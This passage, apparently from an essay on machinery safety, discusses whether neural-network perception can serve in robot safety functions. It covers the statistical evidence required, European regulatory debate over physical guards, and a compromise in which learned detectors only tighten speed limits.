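The cautious position is to keep learned components out of safety functions. European law does not ban them, and European trade unions have asked for independent assessment rather than a ban. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues that the growing use of self-evolving machines makes such assessment more urgent. Ståhl and Romani give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver gets no explanation and has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Because the example is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how often such failures happen.

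A stronger argument for caution is that a safety function needs a lot of evidence. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−r·T), which falls to 5% when r·T is about 3. The usual target for industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets it by testing alone, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running around the clock would take 125 days to reach that total. After retraining the detector, the engineers would have to start again or show that the new network is no worse than the old one.

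Engineers can calculate much of a conventional circuit's failure rate from the known reliability of its parts, but they cannot do this for a neural network that might miss a person because they are crouching or wearing unusual clothing.

Supporters of learned perception point to places where fences don't work well. The unfenced motor-assembly robot and Bricher and Müller's camera system, both described earlier, show that the approach is useful, but their tests were far too small to establish its reliability. Workers approached the motor-assembly robot at most 26 times in the reported run. Even if the network detected every visit, its true miss rate could still be about one in nine.

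Research is moving towards learned perception. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found a trend towards using several kinds of sensor to avoid collisions, while work on standards lagged behind. According to Koetsier, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that humanoids need to keep learning from failures and unexpected situations, because polished demonstrations reveal nothing about rare events. That is a reason to retrain often, but each new version weakens the evidence collected on the previous one.

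The evidence for conventional safeguards also has a gap. A scanner's certified failure rate doesn't include cases where someone reaches over its beam, and many of the accidents described earlier happened during maintenance, when people often have to go inside the guards.

Regulators are also debating when machinery can use alternatives to physical guards. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected to the revision of ISO 12100 because it would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, which France considers incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the group agreed that the draft needed improvement. The minutes do not mention learned detectors in this discussion, but a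 strict rule on guards would leave fewer opportunities to use them.

Until better evidence exists, a sensible compromise is to let a learned detector tighten the robot's safety limits but never loosen them. A safety-rated scanner sets the highest permitted speed, and a camera network may lower it, for instance when it detects an arm above the scanner's beam. If the network misses the arm, the robot moves no faster than it would have without the network. Engineers can retrain the network without weakening the approved limit, provided they set that limit without relying on the network.
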